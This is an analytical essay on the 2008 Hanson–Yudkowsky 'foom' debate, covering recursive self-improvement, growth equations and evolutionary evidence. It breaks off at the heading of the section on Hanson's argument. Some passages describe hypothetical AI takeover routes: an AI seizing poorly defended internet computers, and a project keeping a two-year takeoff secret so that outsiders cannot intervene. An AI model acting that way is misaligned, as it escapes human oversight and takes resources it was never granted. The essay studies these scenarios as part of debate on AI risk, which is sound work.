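# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky Foom Debate: How Well Each Side Engaged Its Critic, and Whom an Observer Should Have Believed

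## Who debated, when, and what they disagreed about

The Hanson–Yudkowsky foom debate was an exchange of blog posts in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial-intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued about what would happen once machines could improve machines. Yudkowsky expected that one project's AI would start improving itself so effectively that, within weeks or hours, it would be far more capable than anything else on Earth, an event he called "foom". Hanson thought foom very unlikely. He expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but with the gains spread among many firms, people and machines that traded with and copied from one another.

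The two scenarios call for different preparations. If one AI can pass everybody else in a few weeks, its goals determine what happens next, so somebody has to get them right beforehand. If the growth is spread out, property law, insurance and ordinary competition can still constrain it to some degree. The posts ran on Overcoming Bias, a blog the two men shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages, later collected them.

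### The two men in 2008

Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had come to economics late. According to his author's note at the American magazine Reason, he trained in physics and philosophy, then worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. So he had worked in the field he was doubting, though not for fifteen years. In the debate he said he relied most on the work of people who study economic growth.

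Yudkowsky was a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that took that name in 2000 and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute had little standing. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, a writer who began following it in 2006 recalls being embarrassed to mention it because the word "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners. Yudkowsky also wanted to build AI. He wrote in June 2008 that "some of us" wanted to design an intelligence that could redesign itself down to the machine code, and in 2011 he told an audience that the institute planned to keep its most important insights private.

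Each man had a stake in his own scenario. Yudkowsky's institute existed because of the danger he described, and Hanson had specialized in the economics of a rival technology, computer copies of human brains.

Overcoming Bias was a blog about errors of judgment and how to correct them, so its two main writers, Hanson and Yudkowsky, had an extra reason to find a lasting disagreement awkward. They took turns posting, often on the same day, and also replied to each other in the comments. Yudkowsky later moved to a new site, Less Wrong, while Hanson stayed at Overcoming Bias.

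No machine in 2008 came near general human ability. Hanson reported that most older AI researchers thought success by direct programming was many decades away, and he accepted their judgment. Two programs by the researcher Douglas Lenat came up repeatedly: Eurisko, which could modify its own rules but stopped making progress, and Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer common sense by entering a huge number of facts. Hanson was fond of Cyc. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear it even with a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon. He thought the whole field was trying to build intelligence without understanding it, including the neural-network researchers, who had defined themselves against the older, logic-based school.

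### How the exchange ran

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued briefly in June 2008. Hanson had posted on innovation and on past jumps in economic growth, and on 23 June Yudkowsky replied with what he called a "down payment" on his views. Hanson answered the same day. They began debating in earnest in November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–23 June 2008 | Opening posts by both men |
| 12 November | Hanson, "Fund UberTool?", on an imaginary company that improves its own tools until it can take over the world |
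| 18 November | Hanson, "Setting the Stage", with points of agreement and odds; Yudkowsky, "The Weak Inside View", on how to forecast something new |
| 22 November | Hanson, "Emulations Go Foom", on the route to machine intelligence he thought likeliest |
| Late November | Guest posts: two by Carl Shulman on brain emulation, and "Billion Dollar Bots" by James Miller |
| 1 December | Yudkowsky, "Recursive Self-Improvement", with his definition of foom |
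| 7 December | Hanson, "Wrapping Up" |
| 11 December | Yudkowsky, "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions without the arguments |
| 15 December | Yudkowsky, "Not Taking Over the World", the last main post |
| 29 June 2011 | Live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm |
| 2013 | MIRI publishes the book |

The motion at Jane Street, as Hanson gave it in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against, and the audience's vote moved a little Hanson's way. (LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* has the event on "Wednesday June 30", but that Wednesday was the 29th, the date in the book.)

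The book's editors moved posts out of chronological order, so readers following the argument have to check the dates. The exchange of 23 June comes in chapters 11 and 12, after a run of posts from November. Chapter 32, in which Hanson compares redesigning a mind to redesigning a city, dates from February 2010, more than a year after the debate ended. The editors also made minor updates, and they printed only some of Hanson and Yudkowsky's comments and none by other people.

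The book's date of 10 November for "AI Go Foom", the post in which Hanson tries to state Yudkowsky's argument for him, must be a mistake. Hanson opens the post by quoting his own "Setting the Stage", of 18 November, and remarks that the passage "didn't prod a response", so he cannot have written it before the 18th. He first spent several days on his parable of the tool company, then asked Yudkowsky for his analysis, and wrote the summary himself only when none came. The printed date would wrongly put that summary at the start of the November round.

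### Four terms

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI rewrites its own methods of thinking, so that each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky's example is an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job unless the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, in which case it can install the new one in itself and start its next job with a better memory. Yudkowsky insisted that this was different from inventing farming or science, which gave people more food, more knowledge and better habits of inquiry but didn't change the wiring of their brains. When Hanson seemed to credit him with the idea of recursive self-improvement, Yudkowsky pointed to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had proposed that a smart machine could design a smarter one and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

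*Whole-brain emulation* means scanning a particular human brain in fine detail, modeling how its cells behave, and running the model on a computer. Hanson calls the result an "em". The alternative in the debate was "hand-coded" AI, a program that people write using a few big insights and many small ones. Hanson guessed that emulation would take two to six decades and would arrive first, while Yudkowsky thought hand-coded AI was more likely to come first. An em would think like the person it copied, so what it wanted would be less mysterious, though it might run faster and in as many copies as the hardware allowed.

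*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way however often it rewrites itself. In mid-November, Hanson used "unfriendly" for any competitor that came to dominate all the others, and Yudkowsky objected that he had never meant that. He said a mind could be more powerful than everything else in the world and still be Friendly, if it did not go around "killing people or telling them what to do". Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence.

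The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. An AI that foomed could set one up. In principle, a world government could also do so without any AI, so a person can expect a singleton without expecting foom.

### What Yudkowsky meant by foom

Yudkowsky defined his claim only on 1 December, almost three weeks into the main run. He wrote that at some point in the development of AI "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "foom" he meant an AI that was "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could quickly produce technical advances that would take humans decades. He thought these would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The AI might start on this by ordering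 custom proteins over the Internet with a three-day turnaround. A machine as clever as a minor Einstein but unable to act on the world would not count.

Foom starts when an AI reaches a critical point, not when its first line of code is written. In December Yudkowsky rejected a rise of twenty orders of magnitude (twenty factors of ten) in a week as too much. He had in mind something more like some years of work to bring the AI to the critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude up to nanotechnology, and more after that.

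Yudkowsky also loosened the time limit. On 11 December he wrote that his core argument did not require foom to happen within a week, and would still hold if it took two years. A processor running at two billion cycles per second gets through about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week, about 10<sup>17</sup> in two years, and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. A week and a century are very different to people, but they are only four powers of ten apart in processor steps. Yudkowsky called that a narrow window, and thought that if the jump happened at all, its top speed would probably be one that humans would regard as fast. This concession is larger than it looks, because two years is a long time in politics and business, and the claim therefore depends much more on foom being local.

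### How fast, how local, how much warning

A forecast of this kind has to cover three questions: how quickly the machines improve, whether the improvement stays inside one project or others share in it, and whether anyone outside sees it coming in time to act. The answers to the first two form a grid.

| | **Local: one project keeps the gains** | **Distributed: many share the gains** |
|---|---|---|
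| **Fast** | Yudkowsky's foom: one AI outgrows everything else in weeks or hours, or at most a couple of years | Hanson's forecast: a transition of a few years, after which the whole world economy doubles every week to month |
| **Slow** | One project draws ahead over decades; neither man argued for this | Growth carries on at roughly today's pace; neither man expected this to last |

Both men belong in the top row, which is unusual for opponents in an argument about AI. Hanson did not expect growth to continue as usual. An economy that doubles every month would be growing about two hundred times as fast as the present one, which by Yudkowsky's figure doubles every sixteen years. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the same post as his definition, writing that most people who objected to his scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson described the dispute in much the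 same way at Jane Street.

In 2008, though, Hanson was less consistent about his main objection. In "Stuck In Throat", posted around the start of December, he restated Yudkowsky's position and listed the parts he could not accept. Speed came first. He could not believe that an AI would go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, with its abilities doubling in perhaps an hour. Then in "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, he called locality "the real sticking point".

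The two complaints are nearly the same, because whether an AI's growth is local depends on its speed relative to everyone else's. Hanson illustrated this at Jane Street with two cases. If an AI takes a year to mature in a world economy that doubles every month, it gains no lead. If it takes a week in an economy that doubles every sixteen years, everyone else has barely grown. He and Yudkowsky agreed there that, with all other speeds held constant, a faster jump is more likely to be local. Hanson could therefore accept almost any rate of growth for the world as a whole. He objected to a large gap between one team's rate and the rate of all the other teams combined, and his complaint in *Stuck In Throat* was that the timescale was so much shorter than the lead one team normally has over another.

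Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed warning less than the other two issues, and they never settled it. As Hanson understood the scenario, the AI would go from "weak and unnoticed" to unbeatable without a stage at which others could see it and still destroy it. If so, nobody outside the project would have any say in what happened. When Yudkowsky allowed for a foom of two years, Hanson immediately replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the foom was still local, and that keeping a secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". A foom of a few days would give no warning because of its speed alone, but a two-year foom would give no warning only if the builders wanted secrecy and were good at maintaining it. That is a claim about people and institutions, which Hanson had thought about at least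 as much as Yudkowsky had.

### What they agreed on, and the odds

Hanson drew up the common ground himself, in "Setting the Stage" on 18 November. He thought the two of them agreed on seven things:

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and is worth thinking about now.
2. Both hand-coding and brain emulation are feasible ways to get it.
3. It will more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far does not strongly suggest the next few decades.
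4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite of whatever they say.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies.
6. Long-term historical trends tell us something about the future, but not a great deal.
7. Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

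Yudkowsky disputes none of these points in his printed reply, the one in which he says the credit belongs to Good. The fifth and sixth points narrow the disagreement over method a good deal. Hanson had granted that trends are weak evidence and that deep theory can beat them. He objected that Yudkowsky had devised his theory himself and that few other people had tried applying it to anything.

Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

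Those figures refer to a scenario in which a single hand-coded AI brings sudden change without warning. Hanson's 1% covers all of these conditions together, so it is not his estimate of the chance that AI turns out dangerous, that growth explodes, or that some group gains a dangerous lead through emulation. (In 2011 he said he could imagine such a lead if computing was already cheap when the first working em appeared.) In a comment that same day, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the historical growth pattern behind his own forecast would not continue roughly as it had, and foom was only a small part of what he thought he might be wrong about.

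The 10% figure is even less reliable, because it is Hanson's guess at Yudkowsky's opinion. Yudkowsky did not correct it. In his two most direct statements of his position, the posts of 1 and 11 December, he wrote "likely" and gave no figure, partly on principle. He had said that his view of intelligence was only strong enough for "loose, qualitative conclusions" about rates of growth, and he was just as reluctant to give probabilities.

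The missing figure makes it hard to say how far apart they were. Less than 1% means odds longer than 99 to 1 against, and 10% means 9 to 1 against, so on Hanson's numbers their odds differed by a factor of at least 11. If "likely" meant better than even, the factor was at least 99. An observer could reasonably treat the first gap as a difference of emphasis between two people who both took the danger seriously, but the second is a flat contradiction. Readers noticed the omission at the time. In the thread under Yudkowsky's December post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, one complained that whenever people told Yudkowsky other outcomes were possible, he answered that foom was possible, as if anyone had denied it. The same reader could not recall Hanson ever giving foom more than a 5% chance.

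Hanson did not think a chance below 1% was a reason to ignore the problem. In the comments on the last main post, he told Yudkowsky that he approved of his working on it, "even if the chances of it happening are rather small". But he worried that if enough people overestimated those chances, the scenario would draw too much attention away from other important ones. He felt the same way about global warming, which he considered a real problem that deserved serious attention but received too much.

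## Yudkowsky's argument that a self-improving AI would advance suddenly

Yudkowsky built up his argument over about ten posts, with detours through liver flukes and the first nuclear reactor, and he never wrote it out as a list. Put together from the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, it has five premises:

1. Throughout history, whatever did the improving stayed almost the same while its products got better.
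2. An AI that can rewrite its own methods of thinking would improve the improver too.
3. A process that feeds its results back into itself in this way will probably either stall or explode. It is unlikely to advance at a pace people would find manageable.
4. Better designs for minds do not become steeply harder to find on the way up to human intelligence, and probably not just above it either.
5. The world already contains a great deal of computing power that a moderately capable AI could suddenly start to use.

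Yudkowsky concluded that AI would at some point make a fast jump. He called his case a disjunction, meaning that he had several separate reasons to expect a sudden rise and not all of them had to be right. This is fair for idle computing power, which could produce a jump by itself. But an AI that merely found more computers would get only one boost. To keep advancing, it would need strong enough feedback from improving itself, and most of Hanson's objections concern the strength of that feedback.

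### The improver stayed fixed

Yudkowsky treated evolution and human thought as two kinds of *optimization*, the power to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Engineers hit such a target when they design a working car, because almost any random arrangement of the same parts could not be driven.

He then distinguished the process that optimizes from what it produces. A cat is complicated, but the process that produced it is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. That process produced new animals for hundreds of millions of years, and the animals hardly ever changed it. Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sex, which altered how selection itself worked. He saw the same pattern in human history. Each scientific discovery helps with the next, but scientists' brains have the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. The first person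 to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from new evidence, could not build it into his own brain. Yudkowsky called the part that stays unchanged a protected level.

Yudkowsky was arguing against Hanson's forecast, drawn from past jumps in growth, that the economy would come to double about every month. In June he told Hanson that he was drawing "the wrong graph". If the next innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, it would barely affect the protected level, and Yudkowsky could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years. An AI that rewrote itself would remove the protected level, and growth might then be far faster than monthly doubling. He did not see how one estimate could cover both cases.

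Hanson replied in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism" that he did not claim growth would be equally fast whichever innovation came next. He was unsure which innovations would bring which rates, and his figure was an overall estimate. He then argued that if changes to the improver matter as much as Yudkowsky thought, the biggest speedups in history should coincide with them. He looked at five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two had changed how evolution worked. He also estimated that humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require the first jump to be far larger than the other two. Finally, he doubted that writing explained the faster growth that came with farming. The two appeared at about the same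 time, but few people could write, and what they wrote helped farmers little.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had read too much into his words, since he had not considered farming when thinking of major innovations. In November he admitted that deriving a testable prediction of this kind "hadn't occurred to me", and explained why he distrusted population and output as gauges. He gave the example of a wolf that burns 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It is a better wolf, but fewer such wolves can live on the same prey. He preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations displace old ones. Hanson had already asked in June why, if changes to the improver did not cause past speedups, anyone should worry that one will cause a future speedup.

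Hanson had the stronger argument here. The point about wolves is sound biology, but it also means that the only data anyone had can't test the theory. By the end of 21 November the two men had nearly agreed. Yudkowsky wrote that changes to the improver are rare, that most large events in the record come from one innovation opening the way to others, and that growth can accelerate without any change to the improver. Hanson accepted that changes to the improver may well have larger effects than the average innovation, but added that many other things matter too. The first premise therefore holds as a description of the past, but it gives no evidence that removing the protected level leads to an explosion, because nobody has ever seen it removed.

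### What happens without the protected level

Yudkowsky broke the speed of any optimizer into three parts:

- *Optimization slope* is the number and size of the improvements that lie close to the current design.
- *Optimization resources* are the computing power, trials or individuals available for the search.
- *Optimization efficiency* is how much searching the optimizer gets out of those resources, which depends on its own design.

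Farming increased resources by feeding perhaps a hundred times as many people. An AI that finds a better way to think becomes more efficient, and then uses that efficiency to look for the next improvement.

How far self-improvement goes depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky compared this to k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes in a nuclear reactor. When Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Adding the reactor's fifty-seventh layer raised k above 1, although the atoms in that layer behaved like all the others.

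Yudkowsky put k above 1 for human knowledge, which builds on itself while human brains stay the same. But k was below 1 for every program or tool he discussed that people had applied to itself. The simplest example is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. In his illustration, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which lets it search a little further for more savings. With k at 0.2, the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

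Lenat's Eurisko, a more interesting case, worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could invent and alter rules, including themselves. It began with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It designed a fleet that won the championship of Traveller, a space war game, though it had never played a human before. Yudkowsky thought it more recursive than people or natural selection. Its progress still stalled, even though Lenat pruned its rules. Yudkowsky thought this was because it changed itself blindly or by simple procedures, without the insight that lets a person skip most of a search.

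Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory of why Eurisko stopped, which had led him to build Cyc. Hanson found the theory plausible and thought Yudkowsky should at least explain what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his earlier posts. That was a poor answer, because Eurisko was the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone had built. Its failure could mean that it lacked insight, in which case a cleverer program might take off, or that a mind needs a vast store of knowledge, as Hanson believed, in which case cleverness alone would not have kept it going.

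Hanson's own example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer behind the mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help them build better tools. They produced early versions of hypertext and videoconferencing, but lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked why a team of AIs should fare differently. Yudkowsky answered that most of the work of invention happens in parts of the brain that a mouse cannot improve. If Engelbart expected better editing to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Only the part of that gain that led to better tools would count toward the next round of improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

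Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky seriously thought a modern office worker was only 10% more productive than one from 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only improvements that go back into making improvements, which office work does not do. The distinction is a good one, and it explains Engelbart's failure without appealing to bad luck. But it also makes the theory hard to use in advance, because someone has to estimate the strength of the feedback before the machine exists. In the comments on *Recursion, Magic*, the post about Eurisko, a reader asked whether an AI might need a critical mass of intelligence, like Fermi's pile, and whether anyone could calculate how much. Yudkowsky came closest to answering when he said that an AI would need to do AI theory as human researchers do. He expected that ability to appear at around the human level, and the real foom to start there.

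### Flatline or foom

Yudkowsky explained the mathematics using the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The bond raises his total earnings after t years from 100,000t to 100,500t, which is still a straight line. If he puts each payment into more bonds, the money in them grows by compound interest. The equation changes from y = mt to dy/dt = my, whose solution is an exponential curve.

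More generally, Yudkowsky replaced y = f(t), where total progress depends on how much time has passed, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made.

His most vivid use of the formula was in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, on 5 December. He supposed that chip speeds double with every eighteen months of engineers' work, and that the engineers are brain emulations running on the chips they design. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes nine months and the third takes four and a half. An infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky said that physics would stop this at some point, and that the whole scenario was unrealistic. It also left out gains in intelligence, which interested him most, because the engineers only become faster.

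Yudkowsky used these equations to support a loose claim about feedback. He argued that when a complicated chain of improvements feeds back into its own beginning, it should "either flatline or blow up", and that a gentle takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He did not think anyone could "really solve equations like this" to describe an actual AI.

A small family of equations is enough to test that. Let y be the AI's ability, with y = 1 when it begins to improve itself, let t be the time in years, and let

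dy/dt = 0.1y<sup>p</sup>

The AI starts out improving at 10% a year. The exponent p measures how much its growing ability helps it to improve further.

| p | Solution | Ability reaches 100 | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | y = (1 + 0.05t)<sup>2</sup> | Year 180 | Keeps growing, but more and more slowly in percentage terms; 36 after a century |
| 1 | y = e<sup>0.1t</sup> | Year 46 | Doubles every 6.9 years |
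| 1.5 | y = (1 − 0.05t)<sup>−2</sup> | Year 18 | Becomes infinite at year 20 |

All three have feedback and none stalls, but only the last explodes. Growth neither stalls nor explodes for any p between 0 and 1, so, at least in this family, avoiding both outcomes does not require a law of diminishing returns tuned to one exact value.

Yudkowsky also misjudged his own formula. In the comments he gave y = log t as an example and said that with returns of that sort, the version with feedback would be slower than the original, but in the long run it is faster. If y starts above 1 and follows dy/dt = log y, it grows without limit and eventually outpaces t, while log t grows much more slowly than t. Slow returns alone don't stall a process, but using up its opportunities does, as happens with the compiler.

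The timescale depends on the 0.1, which the theory does not specify, so the curves alone do not imply a timescale of weeks, either. If the AI improved a hundred times as fast from the start, the plain exponential would double every 25 days and rise a millionfold in less than a year and a half, which is within the two years Yudkowsky later allowed for foom. With the original 0.1, the explosive curve takes eighteen years to reach an ability of 100. It goes from 10,000 to infinity in only 73 days, but by then the AI has been improving for almost twenty years, and people would presumably have noticed.

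Yudkowsky put the claim better in a comment that Hanson quoted, where he said it came down to the prediction that an AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole". An AI could in principle advance at any of an enormous range of speeds, and people would experience most of them as either a standstill or an explosion. The strength of this argument depends on how one counts the possible speeds. Suppose the doubling time could be anything from an hour to a million years, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely. There are about ten such steps, and doubling times between one year and a hundred take up two of them. That gives human-paced progress a chance of about one in five, though the range is arbitrary and another would give a different answer. The summary that *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* later passed on to Less Wrong readers put the likelihood much lower, calling it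 "unbelievably low".

### Hockey sticks and older loops

Hanson attacked the two-way split on 4 December, in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". The title refers to startup forecasts in which sales stay low and then rise sharply. He imagined a company that has examined many models of demand for its product and found that they fall into two classes. Investors would lose most of their million dollars in the slow class but make billions in the fast one, so the company argues that the venture is worth backing even if the fast class has only a 0.1% chance. Investors rightly laugh at this, because very few million-dollar ventures ever return billions. Even if half the models someone writes down are explosive, that isn't evidence of how often explosions happen.

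Yudkowsky replied that most AIs would not take off, and that designing a good one was harder than drawing up Microsoft's business plan. But Microsoft and Google exist, he argued, so no universal law forbids hockey-stick growth. Hanson had not claimed that one did. He said only that the "mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens" is weak evidence about whether one will. He was right about that, because anyone can set the exponent p above to 1.5 as easily as to 0.5, so Yudkowsky needed evidence about its actual value.

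Yudkowsky expected something new because he believed past growth had no feedback of this kind. Hanson listed examples of it. Better transport allows people to trade over larger areas, larger markets allow more specialized work, and some specialists improve transport. Growing populations contain more inventors. Tougher equipment opens up more land to farming and mining. The world economy is full of such loops, yet growth has mostly stayed steady for long periods, apart from a few sudden jumps.

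Yudkowsky said these were not what he meant, and the two men spent much of the next day debating what "recursion" meant. Hanson offered two definitions. It could mean accelerating growth, in which case nobody knows whether a given AI would be recursive, or it could mean a loop in which each kind of growth helps the next, in which case nobody knows whether the loop would accelerate. Yudkowsky rejected both and said that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system. He proposed testing for it by giving the system a sudden extra supply of its own product and seeing whether its progress speeds up a great deal or only a little. Hanson asked where "a great deal" begins, and Yudkowsky had no number for that. Their dispute was therefore about the strength of the feedback, although it seemed to be about a definition.

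Yudkowsky applied his test to a real case, the chipmaker Intel. The number of transistors on a chip was then doubling about every eighteen months, a pattern known as Moore's Law. He guessed that the doubling might take nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and seventeen if they had computers from 2018. If so, their computers hardly affected the pace, and nothing like the loop of the emulated engineers existed yet. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

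In the thread under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel employee called Jed, who had run an AI lab in its process-engineering area, wrote that more computing power led to faster progress and that the relationship was probably close to linear. He thought that with computers from ten years ahead, Intel might get through its design cycles hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors depends on manufacturing methods, which require a lot of physical experimentation, and he assumed that faster computers would not help there. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea how much the engineers relied on physics simulations.

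This was a gracious concession, and it matters more than either of them acknowledged. In chip design, at least, the feedback from computers to better computers was already strong in 2008, yet progress had neither stalled nor exploded. Jed attributed this to chips becoming hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra computing power, so a design cycle took about as long as it ever had. Yudkowsky could still say that the engineers' brains had stayed the same, and that a loop with people in it can go no faster than they do. But he had made it sound very odd for steady exponential growth to continue under strong feedback, and chip design was a partial example of that happening.

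### Chimpanzees and easy gains

If each step up in intelligence took far more effort than the one before, a self-improving AI would slow down, however well it used its gains to improve itself further. Hanson pressed the simplest form of this objection, that people take the easy gains first and are left with the hard ones.

Yudkowsky's evidence to the contrary came from human evolution. Natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant power, and he saw no sign that progress slowed. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Our brains are about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. We share about 95% of our DNA with chimpanzees and parted from them only a few million years ago. Yet neither four chimpanzees nor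 four hundred can do the work of one human. He argued that if a blind process could get from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence with so little extra hardware, better minds cannot be that hard to find.

He also thought the comparison "lightly suggests" a threshold at which adding the last necessary part makes a machine far more powerful. But he acknowledged other explanations. A few million years is long enough for a series of useful changes, each leading to the next. Humans might also just be more curious, and so make better use of much the same brainpower. In that case an AI would show no sudden jump at the same point.

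Hanson replied that a factor of four in brain size was "far from sufficient" to show that selection had not met diminishing returns. He asked whether there was any literature on the question, and said that if the finding was Yudkowsky's own, it ought to be publishable. Yudkowsky did not know whether anyone had studied it, but he thought the brain sizes were good enough evidence for his point.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans supports part of the argument by making it hard to believe that improvements became exponentially harder to find on the path from ape to human. But there is no unit for saying how many times as intelligent humans are as chimpanzees, so the comparison can't be used to calculate a rate of return. Natural selection also did not get smarter as brains did, so the fossils can show at most that improvements stayed about as easy to find. If that continued, p in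 the equation above would depend only on how much a smarter mind speeds up the search. A mind that found improvements twice as fast when it was twice as able would have p = 1, and its growth would be exponential. An explosion requires p to be greater than 1, and the comparison has no bearing on whether it would be.

Yudkowsky was scornful of general appeals to diminishing returns. He wrote that to get a smooth takeoff, one would have to make up a curve on which brains became steadily easier for blind evolution to improve and then steadily harder for intelligent designers, with bumps in exactly the right places. He also asked why the easy gains should run out at the human level and not far above it, a good question to which Hanson had no specific answer. Yudkowsky thought the diminishing returns in human economies came largely from bad incentives, clumsy organizations and regulation, which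 a single mind would not have. But Hanson's point about easy gains applies even without these problems, to anything that looks for improvements and takes the best ones it can see.

In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long technical report, which closes the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He now centered his argument on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its hardware or methods. He allowed that the smarter-than-human party could be either a single machine or a well-coordinated group. He proposed that each side write down its curves for these returns and say which ones history had already ruled out. This was close to what Hanson had asked him for in 2008, but Yudkowsky presented most of it as work still to do.

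### Idle computing power

Yudkowsky argued that even an AI with weak feedback from self-improvement might advance suddenly if it gained much more hardware. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then examines the code of operating systems and routers and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet. He noted that it might also rent computers. The AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took five million years to grow about fivefold.

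Yudkowsky did not assume that the extra hardware would make the AI five thousand times as good. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make a middling AI only ten times as fast, which by itself would cut the fifty years to five. But each later improvement would then take effect across all the new machines at once, which could lift k above 1, just as more uranium can make a pile go critical. The hardware therefore helps his argument most if the AI is already close to taking off. As he said of Cyc, no amount of hardware would help a program with nothing there to begin with.

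A less obvious resource was the speed of ordinary processors. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, and chips in 2008 ran about twenty million times as fast. Yudkowsky suspected that having billions of neurons work at once mostly makes up for how slow each one is. If so, a well-designed program could think much faster than a person, even on modest hardware.

In the comments of 2 December, Yudkowsky suggested that a mind roughly comparable to a human one might run on an ordinary desktop of the day, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 that supercomputers would match the human brain by 2008. Yudkowsky said Moravec had been about right on how powerful the machines would be, but had probably overestimated how much power was needed.

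If that was true, it would be the argument's best support for a sudden jump, because whoever discovered how to write such a mind would find hundreds of millions of machines ready to run it. But Yudkowsky added that this was a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it", and he admitted that nobody had evidence against Moravec's higher figure, so an observer could not give the estimate much weight. The case for a hardware surplus depends only on the method arriving later than the machines, so it does not need a figure this extreme.

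### The paths he allowed and excluded

On 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky set out what could and could not happen if he was right. It is the most testable thing he wrote in the exchange.

| His verdict | How the AI develops |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Programmers with little or partial insight build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. It improves itself up to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and then shoots ahead. He called this the major nightmare scenario. |
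| Allowed | Programmers who understand intelligence deeply build a mind that makes only changes it can prove safe. The proofs slow it down and the insight speeds it up. He saw no other way to a Friendly AI. |
| Disfavored | Programmers build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot really modify itself. They push it along smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. |
| Excluded | A self-modifying AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, and then stops. |
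| Excluded | Programmers push an AI that mostly does not modify itself up to human level, then to that of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it still gains no insight into its own workings and does not explode. |
| Excluded | Many specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy takes off together at a faster exponential rate. |

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that researchers could push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, and he said that if they did, it would count against him "to some degree". He ruled out their pushing it smoothly past the cleverest humans. He treated the two cases differently because he expected that a mind of about human level could do AI theory, and that once it could, it would improve itself without the researchers' help. He admitted that he did not fully trust this expectation and didn't know what else to go on.

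Yudkowsky tried to describe what Hanson expected with the economy of specialized AIs, and he warned that he might be attacking a straw man. The mathematics of feedback doesn't rule out such an economy, because an economy can also reinvest its gains in itself. Yudkowsky ruled it out because he thought it would be very hard for AIs of different designs to share their improvements.

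## Hanson's argument from past growth, and which theories to trust about something new

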